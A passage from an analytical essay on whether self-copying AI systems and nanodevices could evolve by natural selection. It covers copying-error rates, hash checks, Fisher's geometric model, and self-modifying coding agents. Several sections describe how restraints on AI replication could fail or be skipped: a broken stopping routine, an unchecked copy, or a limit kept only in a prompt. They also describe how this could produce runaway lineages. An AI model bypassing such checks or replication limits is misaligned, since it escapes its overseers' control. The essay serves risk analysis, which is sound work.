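Once the material runs out, selection can continue only if some devices die. If every device survives and none can reproduce, they all have the same fitness, w, and the covariance is zero however much the devices differ. Yudkowsky measures generations by the fraction of the population that has been replaced, so replacing half the population counts as half a generation. If 1% of the devices wore out and were replaced each year, 234 generations would take 23,400 years. He expected diamond machines to be so durable that less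 than one generation might pass before the Sun died.

Metzger objected in 2004 that many single-celled organisms evolve without any fixed life span. This doesn't remove the need for replacement, since bacteria that never grow old still starve or get eaten. More persuasively, he also expected death to remain frequent, "especially when less prepared entities meet more prepared ones". Deaths can cause selection as well as make room for replacements. According to a review essay in Inference, the same principles apply whether selection is seen as extra deaths among worse variants or extra reproduction among better ones.

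*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* gives another reason to expect replacement: computer hardware wears out. An AI system that maintained itself without people would have to keep building new parts, and variants that did this better would persist. That is plausible, but evolution through hardware replacement alone would be slow. If machines lasted five years, 234 generations would take almost 1,200 years. Software can spread between machines much faster.

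According to the same essay, anyone who denies such evolution must assume that not one of quadrillions of variants ever has an advantage above zero. This doesn't follow, because an advantage can be above zero and still far too small to matter, as in the nanodevice example. The number of variants does make a difference, though, because the largest advantage among quadrillions might be much greater than the typical one, and the variant with that advantage would spread first.

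### Which premises hold for AI

AI systems could copy themselves as exactly as Yudkowsky's nanodevices do, since computers routinely make perfect copies of files. But exact copying also works against his conclusion, because it preserves any useful difference that does arise, so later generations can build on it. His nanodevices copy so well that almost nothing new appears, and corporations copy too poorly for selection to accumulate changes. A population that copied exactly but also had a separate source of variants would avoid both problems.

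AI systems have such sources, so the premise of small variation is doubtful. His nanodevices differ by an atom, but two versions of a language model may have different training data or instructions, and one may attract thousands of times as many users as the other. Metzger thought that differences in experience alone could give some entities an advantage. This would apply to AI agents that keep memories and pass them on.

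Selection needs very few generations when differences in reproductive success are large, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' accuracy market. Animal breeding can be fast for a similar reason. If a breeder lets only one animal in ten reproduce, that animal has ten times the average number of offspring and the others have none. This difference is far larger than the 3% in Yudkowsky's example.

How many generations AI systems go through depends on what counts as one. Companies start and stop running instances constantly. Each instance that stops frees computing power for another, so copying could continue, unlike with nanodevices that had used up the Earth. If instances inherited something useful from their predecessors and the population turned over every hour, a variant with a 3% advantage would grow from 1 in 1,000 to half the population in less than ten days. But a new instance usually starts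 from the same weights and instructions as the last one, so changes don't accumulate. Model versions do inherit changes, but new ones take months to appear. At four generations a year, a variant with the same 3% advantage would need almost 60 years to reach half the population, although one that left twice as many copies would need only two and a half.

Yudkowsky's calculations also assume that the advantage stays constant. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* objects that real advantages depend on circumstances. One copy of the gene variant behind sickle cell disease protects people against malaria, but that protection is useless in a city without malaria. AI systems also face changing tasks, prices and rules. This is a fair criticism of the figure of 768 generations, but it doesn't show that selection would be stronger. If a 3% advantage became a 3% disadvantage every second generation, the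 variant would not become more common. Instability speeds up selection only when it occasionally produces a very large advantage, as in the essay's example of a drought that kills everyone without a certain trait.

The corporate example may fit AI better than the nanodevices do. People, and increasingly AI systems, design complicated new versions, and success or failure then determines which ones remain. Boudry and Friederich consider evolution less Darwinian the more it is directed by intelligent agents, and selection would indeed contribute little to the design here. It could still determine which goals became common. If one of 1,000 existing versions has an unwanted goal, selection needs only about ten bits to single that version out, the equivalent of halving the field ten times. Yudkowsky's list covers what selection would need to build such a goal from small accidental changes, which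 is much harder than spreading a goal that a version already has.

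## How rare can copying errors be made?

Yudkowsky's nanodevices hardly evolve because he assumes that they copy their instructions almost perfectly. Computers already come close to this when they copy files. Their parts make mistakes, but engineers store extra information that lets a machine detect or repair these errors, and can make the remaining ones about as rare as they like. This protects only the information that the machine checks, and an AI system can change in ways that no file check would reveal.

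### Voting, codes and hashes

The simplest kind of error correction is a majority vote. A computer keeps three copies of a file and, for every bit, uses the value that at least two of them share. Suppose each copy of a bit is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote fails if two or three copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. If p is 1%, the vote fails about 0.03% of the time. If p is one in a million, it fails about three times in a trillion.

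Three copies take up three times the space, and error-correcting codes can achieve more with less. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, gives the example of the Golay code, which adds 11 check bits to every 12 bits of data. The code permits only certain 23-bit strings, and any two of these differ in at least seven places. If up to three bits flip, the damaged string is still closer to the original than to any other permitted string, so the computer can restore it. With an error rate of 1% per bit, the methods compare as follows:

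| Method | Bits stored for 12 bits of data | Chance that some of the data comes out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12 | 11.4% |
| Majority vote over three copies | 36 | 0.36% |
| Golay code | 23 | 0.008% |

In a 1991 post to the newsgroup sci.nanotech, Tom Schneider of the National Cancer Institute likewise preferred codes to multiple copies as a way of preventing mutations in self-copying machines. He cited a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, which shows that a suitable code can make errors as rare as anyone wants. (The noise has to stay below a certain limit, which depends on how much redundancy the code has.)

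A hash can detect copying errors but not correct them. It is a short string, often 256 bits long, that a computer calculates from a whole file, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated string. After copying a file, the computer compares the copy's hash with the original's. If they differ, it discards the copy and makes another. A checksum is a simpler version of the same idea.

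### Copying a trillion-parameter model

A model with 10¹² parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two terabytes. If one bit in a trillion goes wrong during copying, an unchecked copy has about 16 errors.

DNA has a much higher error rate, about 10⁻⁸ per base per generation according to *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. For bacteria, the National Research Council's *Build a Synthetic Self-Replicator* (2005) gives one error per billion bases copied. A base carries two bits, so the computer in this example copies each bit about 5,000 times as accurately as DNA does at the first rate. But the model is far larger than a genome. A human genome has roughly three billion bases, so copying it at that same rate introduces about 30 errors. Without any checks, copying the model would introduce about half as many.

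A hash would catch practically all the bad copies. A 256-bit hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a randomly corrupted copy has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of matching the original's hash. If a billion computers had each made a billion bad copies every second since the Big Bang, the chance that even one copy would have passed would be less than 10⁻⁴¹.

With 16 errors expected per copy, only about one copy in nine million would be perfect, so a computer that recopied the whole file after every failure would take far too long. It can instead divide the file into a million blocks and give each block its own hash. About 16 blocks fail the check, and the computer recopies only those. The chance that any of them fails a second time is about 1 in 4,000, and in that case the computer makes a third attempt.

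The rate of one in a trillion is only an assumption, and older storage did worse. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2007 study at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, that found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted out of about 97 petabytes written over six months. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would have about 2,400 bad bytes on average, but the damage probably came in clumps. The study detected 500 errors. If these account for all the corrupted data, each error averaged about 256 kilobytes, and only about one copy in a hundred would have been damaged. Hashes would have caught these errors too, since they detect one wrong bit as reliably as a million.

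### Eigen's error threshold

Selection can preserve a useful variant only if copying is accurate enough. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate it has to be for self-copying molecules, and the same reasoning applies to files. Suppose the best variant leaves σ times as many copies as its average rival. If it is L symbols long and each symbol has probability u of changing, a copy is exact with probability (1 − u)^L. Exact copies of the best variant therefore increase relative to the rivals only if

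σ(1 − u)^L > 1

If the product is below 1, copying errors destroy the best variant faster than its advantage spreads it. In the Price equation, the loss in transmission then outweighs selection.

Hintze's small models were safely above the threshold. They made 43 exact copies out of 60, so an original needed to leave only about 1.4 times as many copies as its altered offspring, and those offspring failed to reproduce at all. For the trillion-parameter model without checks, if every bit mattered, the best variant would have to leave almost nine million times as many copies as its rivals to survive an error rate of one in a trillion. But many bits in a neural network probably make little difference, and if only one in a hundred mattered, an advantage of 17% would be enough. If copies were checked with hashes, any advantage would be enough.

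Ordinary file checks keep the copying of AI systems far more accurate than Eigen's threshold requires, so heredity is not a serious obstacle to their evolution. But the same checks remove the random variation that selection needs. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, states that replicators of any kind are merely "units of selection" and cannot evolve if they lack variability. Natural selection from copying errors works best when most copies are sound but a few carry a change that their own copies inherit, as happens in biological organisms. If owners check every copy of an AI system, any evolution would have to start from changes that someone or something makes on purpose, or from faults that the checks miss.

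### Encrypted instructions

Engineers who worried about self-copying machines wanted to keep them from evolving. Schneider's 1991 post quotes another newsgroup reader, Mike Higgins, who remembered a solution by the computer scientist Merkle: "Encrypt the genes of your nanomachine replicators." Merkle later took part in a February 1999 workshop in Monterey that led to the Foresight Institute's guidelines on molecular nanotechnology. According to the guidelines, a device that carries a description of its own manufacture should "encrypt it such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint". They also call for replicated information to be error-free and discourage mutation outside sealed laboratories.

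With some common encryption methods, though, one flipped bit in the encrypted text changes only the matching bit of the decrypted text, so the choice of method matters. Ray designed Tierra's language so that programs could still work after being changed, whereas the Foresight Institute wanted changed programs to fail.

A device with an ordinary checksum could keep copying itself, including its errors, if the checking step failed. A device with encrypted instructions can't skip decryption, because it couldn't read them. The forum post *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check* describes a checksum with the same property, where disabling the check makes every byte illegible. To let one mutation through, the check would have to fail for that byte and keep working for all the others.

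Whether copies inherit an error also depends on what they are copied from. In Yudkowsky's version, every new device receives a copy of the original encrypted instructions, so damage to the parent's body doesn't change what its offspring inherit. The owner of an AI model could similarly make every copy from one protected file. The computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, and an error in memory might then change how that instance behaves, but the error would disappear when the instance stopped. If an AI system copied its own working memory instead, its copies could inherit the error.

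### The dispute over space probes

Astronomers argued about mutation in self-copying machines even earlier. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler proposed that a civilization could explore the galaxy with probes that build copies of themselves from local materials. After the first few probes, he wrote, their makers would have "no further expense". According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), he estimated that the probes would fill the galaxy in 300 million years. Since nobody had seen one, Tipler concluded that there were no other intelligent civilizations.

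Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a wise civilization would never build such probes, because a mutation might remove the limits on their reproduction. The probes could then convert all the matter in the galaxy into more probes or turn on their makers. According to a summary in Science Frontiers, some readers had suggested in 1982 letters to *Physics Today* that radiation in space could alter the probes' programs and so change their behavior and objectives.

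Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, thinks Tipler had already answered the worry about copying errors. Tipler admitted the danger but said that engineers, unlike evolution, could build in restrictions on faulty reproduction. Wiley adds that a simple checksum might be enough to keep any mutant probe from functioning. He also compares probe replication with cell division. Filling the galaxy would take about 10¹¹ replications, while a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. The risk of one cancerous probe in the whole galaxy should therefore be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer.

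The comparison with cells is weak. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) objects that a probe corresponds to many cells, because it has many parts and complex software. There is also no guarantee that copying a probe is as safe as dividing a cell. Wiley's argument from engineering is stronger. Computer memory leaks charge, so the machine has to rewrite every bit many times a second, yet undetected, uncorrected errors are extremely rare.

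In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, biologist Axel Kowald (2016) argues that a self-copying probe's machine tools could deteriorate "without a single bit being changed" in its computers. He compares them to ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins. Ribosomes themselves contain proteins, so ribosomes that make mistakes produce worse ribosomes. The error rate stabilizes if their accuracy is above a critical level, but below it each generation is worse than the last until the cell can no longer make proteins. Biologists call this collapse an error catastrophe. They use the same term for populations that fall below Eigen's threshold, but here the faults are in the machinery that reads the instructions.

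He illustrates this with a simple model. Each generation of probes works 95% as well as the one before, and replication slows as quality falls. Replication stops when quality drops below 10% of the original, which happens after 45 generations. If the stars are five light years apart, the probes never get farther than 225 light years from home. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 years for the next 100.

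Kowald assumes the steady 5% loss. He accepts that engineers could make probes accurate enough to avoid it, but argues that they wouldn't want to. Quality control takes time and equipment, and builders who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer fast probes to ones that still work 100,000 years later.

Ellery (2022) replied that error-correcting codes can make replication as accurate as necessary. Such codes correct mutations in the instructions, but the errors Kowald describes occur in manufacturing. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) treats the two separately, with codes for the instructions and precise measurement and calibration for the parts. That seems a better answer, because a probe that measures every part against a fixed standard doesn't depend on the accuracy of its parent's tools. It doesn't answer Kowald's economic argument,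 however, since measurement is one of the costs he expects builders to cut.

AI systems that copy themselves onto computers made by people avoid Kowald's problem, because a worn or inaccurate machine doesn't build the next one. The problem would arise only if the AI systems also had to manufacture their own hardware.

### Faults during computation

Wiley's examples of reliable engineering are about storing and copying data. Processors also make mistakes when they calculate, and these are harder to detect. If a chip multiplies two numbers wrongly and reports no error, the computer stores the wrong answer as reliably as it would the right one. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that such errors get past the error-correcting codes built into computer systems.

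Silent errors are rare on a single machine but common in a large fleet. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* reports that Meta found silent errors on about one machine in 1,000. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that silent corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks. Obvious failures are much more frequent. Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,384 processors, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

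When an error occurs during training, there is no finished model to compare with yet. Xia and colleagues deliberately corrupted the training of two small language models, with 135 million and 124 million parameters, to test what such errors do. In 1% of the training steps, they picked 100,000 numbers in one part of the network and flipped four random bits in each. They then compared each model's loss (its error on the training task) with that of undisturbed runs.

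Errors in most parts of the forward calculation, in which the model processes text, made the loss jump, but further training largely repaired the damage. Errors in the part that determines which other words the model attends to when it processes a word were the exception. They changed the loss only modestly at the time but left the largest difference at the end of training. A developer who watched for sudden jumps in the loss could therefore miss the errors with the most lasting effects. Later checks would preserve those effects, because they compare each copy with a hash of the finished weights, which already contain them.

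Xia and colleagues injected far more errors than a real training run would normally contain, and they measured loss, which is weak evidence about a model's goals. Their experiment shows that silent errors can have a lasting effect on a model, but it gives no reason to expect that a few of them would change its behavior in any way that matters.

The proposed protection runs the vulnerable attention calculation twice and compares short fingerprints of the results, while other safeguards cover the rest of the network. In tests on two larger models, the whole system added only 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Repeating a calculation works for momentary faults because they are unlikely to happen twice in the same way, but a permanently defective circuit could give the same wrong answer both times.

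A fault that all the checkers share also defeats majority voting. The formula 3p² − 2p³ holds only if the copies fail independently. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the vote fails about three times in a trillion. But if one in a thousand of those errors affects all three copies at once, perhaps because the same faulty program wrote them, the vote fails about once in a billion, over 300 times as often. Adding more copies would not help with shared errors, and any program that checked the checker could have its own fault.

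### Changes outside the checked file

Some errors copy themselves without ever appearing in the instructions, like the robot-arm defects that Yudkowsky compared to prions. Freitas and Merkle's book quotes Chris Phoenix, who called this "physical mutation". Something similar could happen in software. If an AI agent writes a misleading note in its memory, and later instances read the note and pass it on, the mistake spreads even though hashes show that every instance has the same weights. The owner could hash the memory too, but memory is supposed to change, so a mismatch would not mean that anything was wrong.

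*To evolve or not to evolve*, a paper by Ellery and Gusz Eiben, therefore proposes other safeguards in addition to error correction: freezing the neural weights of self-replicating machines so that they can't learn while running, removing their ability to transmit to each other, and giving them kill switches. Those restrictions might suit a machine that builds equipment on the Moon, but they would make AI agents much less useful.

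Checks also work only if whoever makes the copies uses them. By Kowald's argument, a maker might leave them out because a replicator that does less quality control can reproduce faster. This incentive is weak for software, because calculating a hash takes little computation compared with running a large model. A more likely reason is that the maker wants a different version. Anyone who can decrypt the instructions can change them, encrypt the result and calculate a new hash, and every later check will then protect the altered version. The Foresight guidelines can only discourage such changes. They note a similar problem with banning nanotechnology, since a ban that was 99.99% effective would leave its development to the 0.01% who evaded it.

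## Could a miscopied AI outcompete the original?

Some copying errors will get through because a check fails or nobody runs one. For such an error to start a rival line, the miscopied AI has to work, leave more copies than the original and pass the error on. Yudkowsky's side of the dispute expects that this will almost never happen, since a random change to a complicated design is much more likely to harm than improve it. In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher expressed that intuition mathematically.

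### Fisher's geometric model

Fisher represented an organism as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each trait. The optimum, which is the best possible combination of traits, is another point at a distance *d* from the organism. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to the optimum.

Let θ be the angle between the mutation and the straight line to the optimum. By the law of cosines, the squared distance after the mutation is d² + r² − 2dr cos θ. This is smaller than d² only if cos θ is greater than r/2d, so the mutation has to point at least roughly the right way. That is easy with two or three traits. With thousands, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the line. The cosine then follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1/√n, and the chance that a mutation helps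 is about

1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If d is 1, the formula gives these chances:

| Traits the mutation affects (n) | Chance of helping if r = 0.1 | Chance of helping if r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 49% |
| 100 | 31% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 5.7% | 44% |
| 10,000 | about 3 in 10 million | 31% |

*Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model* (Hwang, Park and Krug, 2016) explains that when n is large, a mutation has an appreciable chance of helping only if its size is less than 1/√n of the distance to the optimum. Fisher concluded that complex adaptations have to be built from small mutations. But small mutations also bring small benefits. In the table's bottom-right cell, 31% of mutations help, but the average helpful one covers only about 0.006% of the distance to the optimum.

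For a self-copying AI, the optimum is the combination of traits that would make it leave the most copies. This may be far from what its designers wanted, and the farther an AI is from the optimum, the more likely a copying error is to help it leave more copies. If an AI with 10,000 traits were ten times as far from the optimum (d = 10), an error of size 0.1 would help 31% of the time instead of 3 times in 10 million.

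The formula doesn't show which of these cases is realistic. Fisher calculated the odds for a mutation of a given size but, as *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out, left open how likely each size is.

### The cost of complexity

The geneticist H. Allen Orr later used Fisher's model to argue that complex organisms face a "cost of complexity". According to *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, this cost is slower adaptation, and complex organisms also take smaller steps toward a fixed optimum. If the same were true of AI systems, the most sophisticated ones would be the least likely to benefit from a copying error.

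In the simplest version of the model, every mutation affects every trait. Biologists call an effect on several traits pleiotropy, and they disagree about how far it extends. *Adaptive mutation of biochemical reaction constants* (2007) cites experiments on mouse skeletons in which a typical mutation affected only about five traits. *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* reports that recent studies favor a modular picture, in which a gene affects only a group of related traits. *Extent and context dependence of pleiotropy revealed by high-throughput single-cell phenotyping* describes a competing view, drawn from large genetic surveys, that many genes indirectly influence many traits.

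In Fisher's model, modularity can make a random error more likely to improve a complex design, but only in some circumstances. Suppose an error of size 0.1 affects just five of an AI's 10,000 traits. If the whole distance to the optimum (d = 1) lies in those five traits, the error has about a 46% chance of helping. But if all 10,000 traits are slightly off, those five account for a distance of only about 0.02, and an error of size 0.1 overshoots too far to help, whatever its direction. Modularity therefore helps most when one part of a design is badly wrong and the rest is nearly right.

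The cost of complexity also depends on the optimum staying fixed. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* finds that when the optimum moves, more complex organisms take larger steps. This is plausibly because they fall further behind while waiting longer for a helpful mutation, so a larger step is then an improvement. AI systems face changing tasks and prices, so a moving optimum probably describes their situation better than a fixed one.

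### How often a rival would appear

A helpful error can still die out by chance. The rule that it survives with a probability of about 2s, where s is its advantage, has a simple derivation. Suppose each copy of the improved variant leaves a random number of copies, 1 + s on average, while the original only replaces itself. Let π be the chance that the variant's line survives. The line dies out only if the lines of all its copies die out, and if the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for independent chance events), this gives

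1 − π = e^(−(1+s)π)

When s is small, the solution is close to 2s. For a 3% advantage, the exact solution is 5.8% instead of the rule's 6%.

The number of successful rivals that arise in each generation is then about

N · U · p · 2s

where N is the number of new copies per generation, U the average number of undetected errors per copy, and p the probability that an error helps. Take a million copies, one unchecked error in each, a one-in-a-million chance that an error helps, and an advantage of 3%. (One in a million is about what Fisher's formula gives for 9,000 traits, with r = 0.1 and d = 1.) The result is 0.06 successes per generation, or one about every 17 generations.

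Checking every copy with a 256-bit hash cuts U by a factor of about 10⁷⁷, which lowers the expected number of successes to 6 × 10⁻⁷⁹ per generation.

Almost all of this protection comes from U. The estimate of N could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and s by a factor of ten. The probability p might be wrong by much more, but it can't be greater than 1. If every error helped, the rate would be a million times higher, but with hash checks it would still be only 6 × 10⁻⁷³. So when the checks work, how often random errors are improvements makes no practical difference. It does matter for copies that nobody checks, and for the parts of a system that the checks don't cover.

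### Random changes to ordinary code

Hintze's compact programs almost never survived a random change, but larger programs survive one more often. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, made random changes to 22 programs, including widely used ones such as the search tool grep. Each change copied, deleted or swapped a statement in the source code or an instruction in the compiled version. On average, 36.8% of the altered programs still passed all their tests, and even for the least robust program, 21.2% of altered versions did.

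Weak tests don't explain the result. Four of the programs were simple sorting routines with tests that covered every line, and about 27% of the changes to them did no detectable harm. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 surviving variants of one routine by hand, and all of them still sorted correctly. Some spaced their output differently, and others did redundant work. They also let harmless changes accumulate in a small sorting program, and variants 250 changes away from the original still worked.

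Occasionally a change improved the program. The researchers planted a bug in each of 11 programs, set aside the tests that would reveal it, and produced 5,000 variants of each program that still passed the remaining tests. For eight of the programs, at least one variant repaired the bug. This fits the modular case in Fisher's model, since each program had one thing wrong and was otherwise fine.

These changes are gentler than bit flips, since they rearrange statements that already make sense. Nearly two-thirds of them still made a program fail at least one test.

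### Random faults in neural networks

Most weights in a neural network can change a little without much effect. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) simulated accidental hardware faults in three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. They flipped one random bit at a time, in either a weight or an intermediate result, and tested the models on 13 sets of questions and problems. The largest average drop in score was about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5 on mathematics and programming.

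In Fisher's terms, most bit flips are very small mutations and a few are enormous, and those few cause most of the damage. The models stored each number in 16 bits. Some of these bits give the number's digits, and others, called the exponent, give its scale. Flipping the top exponent bit can multiply a small number by 65,536. In one model, such a flip in an intermediate result cut accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions from 84% to 63%, while flips in the other 15 positions left it at 80% or more. If one flip in 16 lowers accuracy by 21 points and the rest have no effect, the average loss is 1.3 points, which is almost exactly what Huang and colleagues measured for random flips under those conditions.

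The damage also grows with the number of flipped bits. For the smallest of the three models, average accuracy across all tasks was about 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one flipped bit and 61.9% with two in the same weight. When many bits flip at once, *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) warns of incoherent output, drifting meaning and sudden failures to generate any text.

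A network that tolerates copying errors gives selection more working variants to act on, but a harmless error isn't necessarily an improvement. Huang and colleagues report average accuracy, which can't show how many individual bit flips improved the network. In most cases, changing one weight among billions probably has far too small an effect to influence how often a model is copied.

### Better models among the neighbors

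Larger random changes sometimes improve a network. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added a small amount of random noise to all the weights of language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They tested 1,000 altered versions of each model on reasoning tasks. Few altered versions of the smallest models improved, but a substantial fraction of those made from the large models did, and for some tasks most of them did.

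This looks like the reverse of a cost of complexity, but the number of weights in a model is not the number of traits, n. Gan and Isola cite research suggesting that only a few directions of change matter for any one task, so n may be small even in a model with billions of weights. A general-purpose model is also some way from the best it could be at any particular task, which makes d large. In Fisher's formula, a small n and a large d would both raise the odds that a random change is an improvement. The altered versions that improved most at one task tended to get worse at others.

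Some of the improvement was superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, Gan and Isola picked the 50 best versions of a model out of 3,000 and let them vote on each answer. The vote gained 19 percentage points on problems where the original model had found the right answer but written it in a form that the marking program rejected, and about 12 points on problems that the model had got wrong.

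Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, doubt that changing the weights contributes much to the gains. They gave each version of a model a fixed random preference for some words over others, without changing its weights. After the same selection and voting, accuracy on a harder mathematics test rose from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% when they added noise to the weights. They conclude that varied answers, selection and voting can explain the gains, though they don't rule out that better models exist with similar weights.

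A copying error produces one altered model, without 49 preselected others to vote with, and Gan and Isola found that a single selected version did much worse than 50 together. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a stricter search, which kept the best 20 of 300 randomly altered versions and retested them on fresh examples to weed out those that had just been lucky. The researchers examined 72 combinations of a model and a behavior, all from the eight models in which the search found any improvement. They sorted the combinations by how wide a range of nearby weights produced the behavior. The search never found a lasting improvement in the quarter with the narrowest ranges, and it found one in only 17% of cases in the quarter with the widest.

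The premise that random changes almost never help is therefore too strong for large neural networks, at least when success means doing better at one task. If one error in ten helped, the unchecked population in the earlier example would produce 6,000 successful rivals per generation instead of 0.06. But these experiments don't show how often a copying error would help, because they changed every weight slightly, whereas ordinary copying errors change a few bits out of trillions.

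### Losing a restraint

Fisher's model estimates how often an error brings a design closer to an optimum. But if designers have deliberately limited a replicator's copying, an error can help it spread just by breaking the limit. One example is the self-copying machine with the broken stopping circuit, from a comment on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. Its descendants need no new abilities and don't have to outperform the original, which has stopped copying itself.

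Both p and s can be much larger in such a case. Suppose a program is ten million bits long, and flipping any of 500 of those bits would disable its stopping routine without harming anything else. One random error in 20,000 would then disable the routine, which is 50 times as likely as a helpful error in the earlier example. A variant that leaves two copies while the others leave one has a roughly 80% chance of surviving its first generations. A million copies with one unchecked error each would produce about 40 runaway lines per generation.

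Ordinary testing could easily miss some copying errors. Schulte and colleagues changed only code that their tests ran, because a change anywhere else would pass automatically. A program could therefore lose a stopping routine that no test triggers and still pass every test. Something similar could happen in a neural network, where a fault may change behavior as well as ability. When Huang and colleagues injected faults into DeepSeek's model, it sometimes switched from English to Chinese, which a loss of accuracy doesn't describe well. They did not test whether accidental faults make a model ignore limits on what it may do.

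Cancer is a familiar biological example of miscopied cells outcompeting the originals. Healthy cells divide only when signals from the body permit it, and mutations can disable the genes that enforce this. The mutated cells then outgrow their neighbors, even though they are worse at almost everything the body needs from them.

Most cancers require several mutations, because cells have more than one safeguard. Engineers can use the same defense. If a program has three independent restraints and each fails in one copy out of 20,000, all three fail at once in only one copy out of 8 trillion. But the failures don't have to happen at once. A cell that has lost one safeguard may go on dividing normally for years, and any of its descendants can lose another. This is one reason cancer becomes more common with age.

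Error correction works well against this problem as long as the restraint is part of the checked information. A hash check detects a change that breaks the stopping routine as reliably as one that improves it. Error correction also prevents losses from accumulating if every new copy is made from the protected original. Suppose a device's stopping circuit breaks after the device is built, but its instructions are intact. The device will keep making copies, but each copy will have a working circuit and will stop when it should. After 30 rounds, the faulty device will have made 30 extra copies. If its descendants had inherited the fault and doubled every round, there would be about a billion of them.

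However, the check also restrains the system that uses it. Another commenter on *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* calls encryption "a substantial competitive handicap" because a device has to keep decrypting its instructions and can't adapt when conditions change. He expects people to build replicators without it eventually. An AI copy that skipped its hash check would gain little speed, since the check takes little compute, but it could pass on later errors. This wouldn't help the copy at first, but it would let its descendants start to evolve.

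Many restraints on AI agents are also outside the model's weights, where a hash of the weights can't protect them. A limit on starting new instances might be a sentence in the prompt or a permission in the surrounding software, and it could disappear when someone shortens the prompt or moves the agent to a computer with different settings. If each instance passes its prompt and settings on to the next, later instances will lack the limit too.

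## What if the changes are deliberate rather than accidental?

Error correction can make accidental changes as rare as an engineer wants, but the inherited differences that natural selection needs don't have to be accidental. An AI agent that rewrites its own prompt or adds a tool to its own code creates such differences deliberately. If the computer then saves a hash of the new version, later checks protect the change just as they protected the original.

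Deliberate changes can produce successful rivals far more often than copying errors do. In the earlier example, random errors in a million copies produced 0.06 successful rivals per generation, and hash checks cut that to almost nothing. Suppose instead that agents deliberately edit one copy in a thousand, and that one edit in ten gives a 3% advantage. A million copies then produce about six successful rivals per generation, and hash checks don't lower that number. The figures are invented, but the copying-error argument applies only if nobody edits the systems and they don't edit themselves.

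### Five channels of inheritance

A developer could keep the hash of the version that passed its safety tests and refuse to run any other version. That would catch deliberate edits too, but it would also block every useful update. If the developer allows updates, a hash can show whether an item has changed since it was saved, but not whether it is safe.

| Channel | What a copy receives | What a checksum can show | What it can't show |
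|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Skills and tendencies, including those from any training the system gave itself | Whether the weights differ from an approved version | How the difference affects behavior |
| Prompts | Standing instructions, often with a record of earlier results | Whether the text has changed | Whether the new wording has the same effect |
| Memory | Notes on past tasks and conclusions drawn from them | Whether someone has altered a note | Whether the note was wrong from the start |
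| Tools | Programs that the agent wrote or downloaded | Whether a program is still the one the agent saved | Whether that program was ever secure |
| Training data written by another model | Examples to imitate | Whether the data arrived intact | Whether the data carry a trait of the model that wrote them |

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether deliberate changes can accumulate. They named their system after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes each change and then tests it.

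The researchers began with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. At each of 80 steps, the software picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rose with its score on a programming benchmark and fell with the number of working offspring it already had. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code to produce a new agent. This agent joined the archive only if it ran and could still edit code.

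The best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of tasks in existing software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. One new feature let an agent replace specific text in a file instead of the whole file. Another made it attempt a task several times and use a model to pick the best result.

Two comparisons help explain the gains. In one, the original agent wrote all the changes, so improvements to the agent didn't lead to better changes later, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, there was no archive and each agent built on the latest working version, so one bad change held back everything after it. The second comparison is close to a test of selection because it removed the choice among variants, but it also removed the store of older versions. Separating the two effects would require a run that kept the archive but chose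 parents at random.

Two of the final agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. The same thing happened in Avida, where the EQU function depended on a mutation that had halved fitness.

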